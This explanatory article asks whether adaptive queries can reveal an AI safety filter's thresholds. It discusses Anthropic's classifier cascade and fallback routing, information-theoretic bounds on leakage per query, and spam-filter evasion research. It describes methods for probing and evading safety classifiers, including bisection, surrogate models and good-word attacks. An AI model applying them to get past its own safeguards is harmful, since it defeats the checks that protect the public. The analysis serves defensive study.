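# Can attackers learn a safety filter's thresholds from its graded responses?

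## How a safety filter turns a risk score into a response

A safety filter is software that checks the requests people send to an AI model, and usually the model's answers too, for signs of dangerous use. Companies that offer chatbots run these filters because a model that can explain a lab result to a nurse may also be able to help someone grow a pathogen. Most filters are classifiers, which are machine-learning models trained on examples of harmful and harmless text to tell the two apart. They are usually much smaller than the model they guard.

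A classifier computes a risk score, a number that rises with the estimated chance that a request or answer is harmful. The company that runs it picks a threshold, a score at which the system changes its response. Users normally see only the response, but responses differ visibly, so someone who sends many requests and compares the results might learn something about where the threshold is. The same problem came up earlier with spam filters and encryption software.

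### From request to score

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage filter that the AI company Anthropic built to stop its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

While the model reads a request and writes its answer, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The filter's first stage is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum, z, can be any number, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability of harm. A z of 0 means 50%, a z of 2 about 88%, and a z of −2 about 12%. The probe averages z over recent tokens so that one odd word does not trigger the filter. It adds almost no computation because the model already computes the activations.

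If the probe's score stays under a first threshold, the answer simply continues. If the score goes over, the system sends the exchange to a second, more expensive classifier, a specially trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives 1.0 and the second classifier gives −2.0. The final score is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, and with a threshold at zero the user gets an answer despite the probe's alarm. Had the second classifier given +2.0, the final score would have been 1.45 and the user would have got a refusal. (These scores and the zero threshold are invented; the weights are real.)

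Anthropic tested the system on a month of real Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of requests for a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. About 99% of the escalated requests therefore stayed below the final threshold, and the text of their answers would contain no sign that the probe's threshold exists.

The thresholds come from calibration. For several of their test systems, Cunningham and colleagues chose the score at which the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For the first stage of an earlier two-stage version, they instead set the threshold to flag the vast majority of known attack examples. Either way, the threshold applies only to that particular classifier, and if the classifier is retrained, the same policy will probably correspond to a different score.

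### From score to response

A single threshold allows two responses, an answer or a refusal. A company that wants milder options than refusal can divide the scale into bands and assign each a response, called a graded response. For example, on a hypothetical scale from 0 to 100, requests under 30 might get a full answer, those from 30 to 50 an answer with cautions, those from 50 to 70 an answer from a weaker model, and anything higher a refusal.

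Anthropic uses most of the range of possible responses. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes "response steering", in which the system can add instructions to the system prompt when a classifier detects a likely attempt to write spam or malware, so that the model answers more guardedly. In a narrow set of cases, the system stops the model from responding at all. A filter that scores the answer as the model writes it can also cut the answer off partway. With a fallback, the system passes the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

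Some responses apply to a whole account rather than a single request. Anthropic bases warnings for business customers on the amount of violating behaviour across their account, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, so a customer can receive a warning even if no single request stands out. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversed bans. The number of bans is not a count of filter hits, since the company also bans accounts for reasons such as signing up from an unsupported country.

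The threshold can also vary by user. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* mentions "enhanced safety filters", a more sensitive setting that the company may temporarily apply to people who repeatedly break its rules, which in effect lowers the threshold for them.

Real systems run several classifiers side by side, each for its own kind of harm, and the response can depend on which one fired, so a single scale with several bands is a simplification. On Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a flagged cybersecurity request goes to an older model, while the system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning outright. The page links the response to the topic and does not mention how high the request scored. Two requests may therefore get different responses because they fall into different categories, not because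 one scored higher.

### The two kinds of error

The filter blocks every request that scores at or above a threshold. A false positive is a harmless request that it blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives but increase false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite. To illustrate, suppose six harmless requests score 5, 12, 20, 35, 48 and 62, and four harmful ones score 41, 58, 77 and 93.

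| Threshold | Requests the filter blocks | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2 | 0 | 2 (scores 41, 58) |
| 50 | 4 | 1 (score 62) | 1 (score 41) |
| 40 | 6 | 2 (scores 48, 62) | 0 |
| 30 | 7 | 3 (scores 35, 48, 62) | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 40 stops two more harmful requests but also blocks two harmless ones. No threshold sorts all ten correctly, because some harmful requests score lower than some harmless ones. Lowering it further to 30 stops no more harmful requests among these ten, but a company may still do so as a safety margin, in case the next harmful request scores 33.

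Harmful requests are rare in real traffic, so a refusal is weak evidence that the person who got it meant harm. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attempt to build a weapon. A filter that refuses 0.05% of traffic refuses 50 of those 100,000 requests, and at least 49 of them are false positives, however good the classifier is.

A better classifier can reduce one error without adding as much of the other, because it changes the scores themselves. Anthropic changed two of the filters for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. After Amazon researchers reported a way past the cybersecurity filter, the company trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often, so it reduced one error while increasing the other. In August the company rewrote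 the rules behind the biology classifier, spelled out the harmless uses in detail, and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests, and that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends). The post gives no figure for false negatives, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better scores rather than a more lenient boundary.

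### What users of Claude Fable 5 see

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, but the two differ in their filters. Anthropic wrote in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* described them as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example.

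According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a request is flagged in the chat apps, the system normally reruns it on an Opus model, shows a notice about the switch, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, so the label is a clue to which classifier fired. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same split between biology and cybersecurity for the version released in November 2026. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

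Users can see a flag more easily than its cause, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Text that somebody else wrote can therefore trigger a fallback.

Software developers reach the model through an API, an interface for programs, and get a more structured response. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the format. A blocked request returns the ordinary success code, 200, with a field called "stop_reason" set to "refusal". A second field usually names a category: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, or general harms. A sentence of explanation comes with it, but the format has no field for a score.

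API customers have to set up fallback themselves. Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model, but once fallback is set up, each response names the model that answered, and a marker in the content shows where one model took over from another. After a fallback, the system may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. An Opus label on one of those later answers is a result of the earlier request, so customers can't learn anything new about the latest request from it.

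Anthropic has published the policy behind the cybersecurity filter in some detail. In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block, until the company can better limit access to known good actors |
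| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing existing malware | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The public list shows that the decision boundary, the line between inputs that the filter treats differently, is supposed to run somewhere through low-risk dual use. Outsiders can't see a particular request's score or the threshold the filter compares it with. Some of the list's distinctions are also hard to apply. For example, a request to look for flaws in a program belongs in the second or third row depending on whether other models could find those flaws, and the person asking may well not know.

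### Who the attacker is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes white-box attacks on machine-learning systems, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about how it works and uses the same interface as everyone else. Gray-box attacks lie in between. The attacker considered here is close to the black-box case. They have an ordinary account or API access and have read the published policy, but they cannot see the classifier's weights, scores or thresholds.

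This attacker has query access, which means they can send inputs and observe what comes back. NIST's definition covers systems that return labels and systems that return confidences, which are numerical scores. A Fable 5 user gets only labels: whether an answer came, which model wrote it, usually a category if they use the API, and whether a block came before the answer or partway through it. They can also time the response. The attacker is dangerous when they are adaptive, meaning they choose each new query based on earlier responses.

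### What "learning the threshold" can mean

People who worry that a filter leaks its threshold may mean any of four things, which vary widely in difficulty and in usefulness to an attacker.

Read literally, learning a filter's threshold means learning its numerical value. This is the least useful reading, because the number matters only to someone who can also obtain scores, such as an insider or a user of a filter that displays them. An outsider who knows that a filter blocks at 0.7 but cannot see scores cannot tell whether a given request scores 0.2 or 0.69. No one can work out the number from responses alone, either. If a filter blocks whenever the score s is at least the threshold t, then applying the same strictly increasing function to both, such as multiplying by 100, leaves every decision unchanged. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 and a filter with a threshold of 70 can therefore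 give identical responses to every request.

An attacker may want to find the decision boundary for a single subject, meaning which requests get an answer and which get a fallback. Honest users learn some of this too. A security engineer who uses Fable 5 every day will soon have a sense of which tasks go to Opus. But knowing the boundary for network scanning helps little in predicting the one for virology, because a different classifier scores those requests.

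An attacker could try to build a surrogate of the whole filter, which is a copy trained on the original's responses. NIST classifies attempts to extract information about a model this way as model extraction. A good copy would be valuable because the attacker could see its scores and test requests on it without sending anything to the company. Building one is also the most demanding approach, since the copy has to agree with the original wherever the attacker means to rely on it.

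**Getting a single harmful request past the filter** can require much less knowledge than the other two practical goals. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) showed this mathematically for classifiers that divide all possible inputs into two sets, one of them convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). Estimating the whole boundary of such a classifier is hard in general, but the paper's method avoids this by searching directly for an accepted input close to the one the attacker wanted to send. For the simplest of these classifiers, which have a flat boundary, one version of the search needed fewer queries than an earlier technique that reconstructed the classifier first.

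That result assumes that the classifier stays fixed during the search and that "close" has an exact meaning. Closeness is harder to define for requests in ordinary language. An edited request may also pass because the edit removed what made it dangerous, in which case the attacker gains nothing. Anthropic similarly grades reported bypasses of Fable 5 by what they yield. A bypass that yields only routine defensive work counts as minor, one that yields a specific harmful behaviour is more serious, and a "universal" bypass, which opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour, is the most serious.

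## How much a single response can reveal

An attacker with any of these goals has to learn from the filter's responses, and each response reveals only a limited amount of information. Information theory measures this amount in bits. We can use this measure to compare a filter that only answers or refuses with one that has four different responses, and to calculate the minimum number of queries an attacker would need.

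### Bits and entropy

One bit is the amount a person learns from a yes-or-no answer when both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. A surprising answer carries more information than an expected one. In general, an outcome that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so something with a 1-in-8 chance carries 3 bits when it happens, and something certain carries none. The entropy of a response, H, is the average over its possible outcomes:

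H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + ...

Introductory courses often explain entropy through the game of twenty questions, as *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) notes. If each question splits the remaining objects in half, twenty answers are enough to identify one object among 2²⁰, a little over a million.

Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, so a response with k levels carries at most log₂ k bits on average. That is 1 bit for a filter that either answers or refuses, and 2 bits for a filter with four responses. Real filters reveal far less in ordinary traffic, because almost every request gets a full answer. If a filter blocks 1 query in 1,000, each block carries nearly 10 bits and each unblocked query about 0.0014 bits, for an average of about 0.011 bits per query.

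| Share of queries that the filter blocks | Average bits per query |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.081 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 |
| None, or all | 0 |

Anthropic's two-stage filter refuses 0.05% of requests, so its response to a randomly chosen request reveals about 0.006 bits on average. If users could also see which requests the first stage escalated, the average would rise to about 0.31 bits, roughly fifty times as much.

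Attackers choose their requests deliberately, though. The probabilities in the formula are the attacker's own estimates, so a request that the attacker thinks has an even chance of being blocked yields a full bit. If the filter blocks everything an attacker sends, the first few blocks show that it is strict, but once the attacker expects a block every time, another one carries no information.

Entropy counts all the variation in a response, including variation that has nothing to do with the filter. Mutual information counts only the part that bears on a particular unknown. If T is what the attacker wants to know and Z is the response, the mutual information is the entropy of T beforehand minus its average entropy once the attacker has seen Z:

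I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T given Z)

If a service refuses half of all requests by tossing a coin, each response has an entropy of 1 bit but gives no information about the filter's threshold. Some defences add randomness for this reason. When the response depends only on the request and the thresholds, all of its entropy is information about the thresholds.

### Finding a threshold on a visible scale

Suppose a filter scores requests from 1 to 1,024 and blocks any that score at or above its threshold. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the attacker can see the score of every request they send. They don't know the threshold, and all 1,024 values seem equally likely, so they need log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information to identify it.

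An attacker can use bisection to find a threshold among 1,024 possible positions with ten yes-or-no answers. The attacker first sends a request that scores 512. A block means the threshold is at 512 or below, and an answer means it is at 513 or above, so either way 512 positions remain. The attacker then tests the middle of the remaining range, which leaves 256, and repeats this until one position is left after the tenth answer. No method can guarantee success with nine answers, because nine yes-or-no answers can come in only 2⁹ = 512 sequences, too few to tell 1,024 positions apart.

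If the filter has three thresholds and four possible responses, there are 178,433,024 ways to place the thresholds at different positions on the scale, so the attacker needs about 27.4 bits of information to identify the right one. Each response carries at most 2 bits, so thirteen responses carry at most 26, and the attacker needs at least fourteen. Finding each threshold with a separate bisection would take thirty.

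The attacker can't get close to fourteen queries on a scale like this. A query with a score of s shows how many thresholds lie at or below s. For the first query, in the middle of the scale, the four responses have probabilities of about 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, which gives 1.8 bits. If it shows one threshold in the lower half and two in the upper half, each later query in the lower half can get only two different responses, because it tests only one threshold. That threshold takes nine more queries. One query may be enough to separate the other two, which then take eight each. The total is 1 + 9 + 1 + 8 + 8 = 27, only three fewer than with separate bisections.

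Searchers who can ask more flexible questions do better. Han, Rajan and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic Group Testing under Sum Observations*, studied how to locate k hidden objects on a line by asking how many lie in a chosen set of points. The answer is a number from 0 to k and carries at most log₂(k + 1) bits. Their best strategy with all questions fixed in advance gets about 1.81 bits per question for three objects, and it maintains that rate because each question covers alternate slices of the whole line. Someone probing a filter cannot ask about alternate slices, because each query covers everything up to a single score.

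An attacker may also care only about the highest threshold, where refusals begin. In the worst case, the extra levels do not help find it. If the two lower thresholds are at positions 1 and 2, every useful query gets one of two responses, and the attacker still needs ten queries. So when the scale is visible, a graded response speeds up the search for that threshold less than its 2 bits would suggest.

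### When the attacker cannot see the scale

Real attackers usually can't see scores, so they can't pick a request from the middle of the range to begin bisection. A yes-or-no response shows only which side of the decision boundary a request is on, not how far it is from the boundary.

A graded response can reveal more than a uniform refusal. The hypothetical filter described earlier switches to a weaker model once a score reaches 50 and refuses once it reaches 70. If an attacker makes two attempts that score 55 and 85, a filter that refused everything from 50 up would respond to both in the same way. The graded filter passes the first to a weaker model and refuses the second, so the attacker learns that the first scored lower, but not what either score was.

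A graded response gives the attacker only slightly more information, in bits, than a uniform refusal, but it shows which failed attempts came closer to passing and so which way to adjust the next one. With a uniform refusal, all failures look the same until an attempt gets through. The number of queries needed to exploit these hints depends on the shape of the filter's decision boundary, and linear filters are the best-understood case.

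Graded responses give an attacker only a coarse ranking of attempts. Attempts that score 75 and 95 both get a refusal, so the attacker can't tell them apart. If a filter gave each of k responses equally often, two requests picked independently would get different responses with probability 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for two responses and 75% for four. If the filter displayed a numerical score, the attacker could rank nearly every pair.

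The ranking also depends on the responses belonging to one scale, and they may not. On Claude Opus 5, for example, the choice between a fallback and a block depends on the topic. A single comparison may also mislead when a filter scores the model's answer, because the answer can vary from one run to the next.

### A proposed law for the number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proposed a general formula for how many queries an attack on a language model needs. The attacker wants to learn some target T, such as whether an attack will succeed or what a hidden system prompt contains. The signal Z is everything the service shows in response to one query. Kaneko and Baldwin define the leakage as the mutual information I(Z;T), in bits per query, and claim that an attacker who accepts a probability of error ε needs at least this many queries:

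N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

For an error of 1%, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6. By the formula, an attacker would need at least 67 queries against a service that leaks 0.1 bits per query, and at least 665 against one that leaks 0.01 bits. Cutting the error a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, would only double the number of queries. If the formula were right, a company could calculate how safe it was from how much it chose to show users and how many queries it allowed.

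The researchers tested the idea on seven models: GPT-4o mini (which the paper labels GPT-4), DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks aimed to extract a hidden system prompt, get harmful output, or recover text that the researchers had made a model unlearn. They tried only the harmful-output attacks on GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. Some attacks were adaptive, while others just kept paraphrasing the original request, and all stopped at 2,000 queries.

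The researchers varied what the attacker could see. Attacks needed about 1,000 queries when the attacker could see only the text of the answers, about 100 when the attacker could also see token probabilities (how likely the model was to produce each token), and a few dozen when the attacker could see the model's reasoning.

To estimate the leakage, Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small neural network to tell real pairs of signal and outcome from mismatched ones. They computed three estimates this way and kept the highest. They then plotted the number of queries against the leakage, both on logarithmic scales, where a slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the queries. For adaptive attacks, the average slopes ran from −0.97 to −1.03 across the seven models. Kaneko and Baldwin describe all of them as statistically indistinguishable from −1, although their table gives a p-value of 0.039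 for DeepSeek-R1, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. For the paraphrasing attacks, which ignore the extra signals and so can't benefit from them, the slopes ran from −0.32 to 0.26.

### Where the law fails

The formula can't be right as a general lower bound. Suppose a filter is either strict or lenient, and the attacker considers both equally likely. The filter always refuses a certain harmless test request if it is strict and always answers it if it is lenient. A single response to that request leaks exactly 1 bit and identifies the setting with no chance of error. The formula would require at least ten queries to get the error down to 0.1%, and at least twenty to get it down to one in a million.

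The mistake is in one step of the proof. It starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the chance of a wrong guess to the information available. For a yes-or-no target the inequality gives

N × I ≥ H(T) − H₂(ε)

where H₂(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. The proof then observes that H₂(ε) is smaller than log₂(1/ε), and concludes that N × I is at least log₂(1/ε). But H₂(ε) has a minus sign in front of it. Putting something larger in its place gives N × I ≥ H(T) − log₂(1/ε). For a yes-or-no target the right-hand side is negative whenever ε is below one half, so the result rules nothing out. Kaneko and Baldwin kept the theorem and this step in the version they published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

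*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) gives a correct version of the formula. For a yes-or-no target with even odds, the number of queries times the leakage per query (N × I) must be at least 1 − H₂(ε), which never exceeds 1 bit, however small the error ε. If each query leaks 0.1 bits and the allowed error is 1%, the attacker needs at least ten queries, compared with 67 under the faulty formula.

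When the target is one of K equally likely possibilities, the bound takes a different form:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

The bound requires the responses to supply nearly all of the log₂ K bits the attacker is missing. With K = 2 the right-hand side is negative, so the yes-or-no case needs its own version. In the bisection example, K is 1,024 and each response carries at most 1 bit. For an error of 1%, the bound is 8.9, so the attacker needs at least nine queries, and bisection takes ten. For three thresholds and four-level responses, the bound gives fourteen queries, the same as the simple count. An attacker who could only send queries with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a block would need at least about 780 to find the single threshold.

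In this bound, the size of the secret matters far more than the accuracy the attacker wants. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% raises the minimum for the bisection example from 8.9 bits to 9.0. Kaneko and Baldwin derive the same bound for K possibilities, but then replace its numerator with log₂(1/ε) when K is large enough. The simplified bound is true in those cases but very weak. If an attacker is missing 500 bits of a hidden system prompt and wants a 1% error, the full bound requires the responses to leak at least 494 bits in total, while the simplified one requires only 6.6.

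An adaptive attacker chooses each query based on earlier responses. Scarlett and Cevher warn that possibilities that were equally likely at the start may no longer be equally likely when a later query is made. A later query can therefore leak more than any query could at the start, and the value of I has to allow for that. For a filter with k possible responses, log₂ k is always a safe choice.

The claimed law holds, up to a constant factor, when the attacker is choosing between two equally likely possibilities and the signals are weak, noisy and independent. If each response is only slightly more likely under the strict setting than under the lenient one, evidence builds up slowly, as it does when tossing a coin to see whether it is slightly biased, and a smaller error requires more responses. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give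 the law as a known result and show that it can fail when the two possibilities are not equally likely.

One of their examples can be adapted to a filter that either never refuses a certain request or refuses it at random 1% of the time. An attacker who is nearly sure that it never refuses can check this with on the order of 100 tries, because a single refusal would prove them wrong. An attacker who is nearly sure of the opposite needs a longer run of answers to change their mind, and how much longer depends on how sure they were at the start.

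Kaneko and Baldwin show in a second theorem that an attacker facing even odds can succeed with about log₂(1/ε)/I queries. The attacker uses a sequential test, adding up the evidence from each response and stopping once the total is large enough. The strict-or-lenient example is consistent with this, since the attacker there finishes sooner. Some attackers will need far fewer queries, especially against a filter that always gives the same response to the same request.

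### What the tests still support

The experiments are useful even without the theorem. Adaptive attackers who could see token probabilities or the model's reasoning needed far fewer queries than those who saw only answers, across several kinds of attack and models from several developers. A company that shows its users these signals has good reason to expect some attacks to take fewer queries.

The slopes near −1 are weaker evidence for the formula than they look. The theorem is about a fixed secret that the attacker gradually works out, but in the tests T was a flag for whether an attempt had succeeded. For the harmful-output attacks, a moderation classifier set the flag by reading the model's reply, so the full reply already determines T. By the paper's definition, adding token probabilities to the reply can't increase the mutual information. If the estimates rose, either the attempts were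 succeeding more often or the neural network was making better use of its inputs.

Blind repetition would produce a similar slope. If a fraction p of attempts succeeds, an attacker who learns nothing from failures needs 1/p attempts on average. The mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the success flag, which also shrinks as success gets rarer. When p falls from 1% to 0.1%, the number of attempts rises tenfold and the entropy falls about sevenfold, which gives a slope of about −1.2. The measured slopes are closer to −1, so blind repetition is probably not the whole explanation, but an inverse relationship alone doesn't show that attackers used leaked information as the theory describes.

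The tests also didn't compare graded responses with uniform refusals. Token probabilities reveal much more than a label identifying which model wrote an answer, so we can't assume that a visible fallback cuts the number of queries from 1,000 to a few dozen. I expect a smaller effect, but we can't confirm that from these experiments.

*How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, MBZUAI, acknowledges that the leakage estimates are approximations and may miss side channels such as response time. It also suggests treating leakage as a budget: if each query leaks at most I bits and a company allows N queries an hour, an attacker learns at most N × I bits an hour. This limit doesn't depend on the faulty theorem, but it holds only if I really is the maximum. It also limits only what an attacker can learn, so they may still succeed by chance.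 If one attempt in 1,000 gets past a filter, an attacker who learns nothing from failures will succeed after about 1,000 tries on average.

### Leaked decisions and leaked content

A cautious or partial answer can leak information in two ways. The kind of answer shows what the filter decided (decision leakage), and the text may contain some of the harmful knowledge the filter is meant to withhold (content leakage). In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) measured content leakage by testing how much better a smaller model could answer questions about hazardous subjects after reading a filtered model's permitted answers. The answers helped, and the researchers argue that any defence that limits such leakage will also make the model less useful to honest users.

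## How spammers learned from filters that answered them

Email spam filters also compare a score with a threshold, and their scores are often simple enough to analyse mathematically. In the early 2000s, researchers measured how much spammers gained from seeing a filter's verdicts and proved how many queries spammers would need.

### Adding up word weights

A statistical spam filter learns from examples of spam and legitimate mail. A common type, naive Bayes, gives each word a weight that depends on how much more often it appears in spam. The filter then adds up the weights of the words in a message:

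score = log(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + the sum, over all words, of log(P(word in spam) / P(word in legitimate mail))

The first term depends on the share of all mail that is spam. The filter is called "naive" because it assumes that the words in a message occur independently of each other. If the score exceeds the threshold, the filter treats the message as spam.

With base-10 logarithms, a word 100 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail has a weight of 2, and a word ten times as common has a weight of 1. A word ten times as common in legitimate mail has a weight of −1. Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the first term is 0, and that the threshold is 1.5. A message with two telltale words, weighing 2 and 1, scores 3, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds two words that weigh −1 each, the score falls to 1 and the filter lets the message through with its sales pitch unchanged.

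A filter like this is linear, so each word adds the same amount regardless of the other words. The programmer Paul Graham, who helped make such filters popular, wrote that the only ways past them were to add more good words or use fewer bad ones (*So Far, So Good*, 2003).

Heckerman, who began working on spam filters at Microsoft Research in 1997, and his co-authors described how spammers easily got accounts at large mail services such as Hotmail. Before a bulk mailing, spammers might send test messages to these accounts over and over until they understood how to beat the filter. Each test gave them one bit of feedback, because a message either reached the inbox or didn't.

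The spam arriving at Hotmail changed accordingly. In 2003, 5% of it used a certain trick for disguising words. Hotmail and others began to detect the trick, and by 2004 spammers had stopped using it. Over the same period, a trick that was harder to detect rose from 7% of spam to 15%.

### A filter that shows its score

The Apache Software Foundation publishes almost everything about its free spam filter, SpamAssassin. The filter checks each message against hundreds of rules, adds up the points for the rules that match, and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, which is 5.0 by default. The manual, *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf*, recommends a higher threshold for internet providers, such as 8.0 or 10.0.

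Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file* lists the points each rule adds to a message's score. With all the filter's components switched on, DEAR_WINNER adds 3.099 points and UNCLAIMED_MONEY adds 2.427, so a message that triggers both scores 5.526 and counts as spam. Apache tuned the scores so that about 1 in 2,500 legitimate messages would be marked as spam at the default threshold. The file doesn't include the share of spam that gets through at that threshold.

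By default, SpamAssassin also adds a header, a technical line that most mail programs hide, to every message. It gives the message's score, the threshold and the names of the rules the message matched. A sample in Apache SpamAssassin's default settings shows a score of 14.0 against a required 5.0. A spammer with a mailbox behind such a filter can see how far over the threshold a message is and which rules it matched. Mail administrators can remove this header, but the software is free, so spammers can run their own copy.

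Knowing how a message is scored doesn't always help a spammer lower its score. Some rules depend on the server that sent the message, not on its wording. SpamAssassin adds 3.335 points if the server is on one widely used blocklist and subtracts 5 if the company Validity has certified the sender. A spammer who knows both numbers still has to find a cleaner server. SpamAssassin also has a Bayesian component that learns from the mail it processes, so its word weights differ between installations and a spammer's own copy won't reproduce them.

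### What full knowledge and feedback were worth

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a spammer and the filter's operator. The spammer incurs a cost for each change to a message and gains if the message gets through, while the operator gains from correct decisions and loses from errors. Both players know all the costs, and the spammer also knows the filter's weights.

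One test used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list, and the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each spam message. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 afterwards. The researchers then built a filter to counter the spammer's best strategy, and it missed only 93 of the altered messages. It also had no false positives, compared with two for the ordinary filter. But the researchers knew exactly how the spammer would respond, which a real mail service wouldn't.

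The researchers also let the spammer and the filter take turns adapting, and the two never reached a stable state. Once the spammer had overused a set of good words, the retrained filter stopped treating them as good, so the spammer switched to others. The first set then became good again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

Real spammers started with much less information. Graham had argued in 2002 that they couldn't find the good words that would work best, because these differ from person to person, such as the names of friends and family or terms from someone's work. John Graham-Cumming, who developed the spam filter POPFile, tested the idea in 2004 (*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, 2006). When he added random words to a short spam message without any feedback, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

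Graham-Cumming then put a web bug in each message, a remote image that loads when someone opens the message, telling the sender that it arrived. He used this feedback to train a second filter on the words that had worked. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had found a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter, revealing the private vocabulary that Graham expected to protect people. He considered the attack impractical, and blocking remote images stops it.

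### Spammers with and without queries

Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) compared the two situations on a much larger scale. The researchers trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum-entropy filter, which is also linear but chooses its weights jointly to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. They set both thresholds to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes.

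A spammer without access to the filter had to guess which words were good. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Common English words helped, but getting a typical blocked message through usually took over 1,000 of them. The best guesses were words common in ordinary text and rare in spam.

A spammer who could query the filter first found two messages that differed by one word but got opposite verdicts. The blocked message was usually only just over the threshold, so adding a single good word could get it past the filter. The spammer then added dictionary words to it one at a time to find the good ones. A longer version of the search also ranked the good words by strength.

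The table shows how many words the spammer had to add to get half of the blocked spam past the filter, and how many queries it took to find those words.

| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum-entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Educated guesses | 112 words, no queries | 149 words, no queries |
| First good words found | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Strongest good words | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

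The table probably understates the value of queries. Its first row uses whichever collection of ordinary text worked best against each filter, and a spammer who couldn't query the filter wouldn't know which to choose. The best collection for naive Bayes was the worst for maximum entropy, where it took 735 words instead of 149.

The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes under normal conditions, but it was easier to fool with queries. It gave some words very large weights, so a spammer who found those words needed only a few of them to fool it. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter to keep its weights smaller, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words.

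Whether 60,000 queries is a lot depends on how much spam they help the spammer deliver. Lowd and Meek considered it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million past a filter, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

### The cheapest message that passes

A second paper, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005), formulated the spammer's task as a mathematical problem. The attacker can make membership queries, submitting any input and learning only whether the filter blocks it. A filter that answers these queries is an oracle, in the sense that its answers reveal something meant to be secret. The attacker starts with one input the filter blocks and one it allows.

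The attacker also has an ideal message, such as the best sales pitch, and each change to it has a cost. If xᵢ is the value of feature i in the altered message, yᵢ its value in the ideal one, and aᵢ the cost of changing it by one unit, the total cost is

cost(x) = a₁|x₁ − y₁| + a₂|x₂ − y₂| + ...

In the simplest case, every aᵢ is 1 and the cost is the number of words added or removed. The attacker wants the lowest-cost message that the filter allows, or one whose cost is at most some fixed multiple of the lowest. The problem counts as feasible if the number of queries is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and the length of the numbers involved. With exponential growth, each extra feature might double the number of queries, and the attack would soon become impractical.

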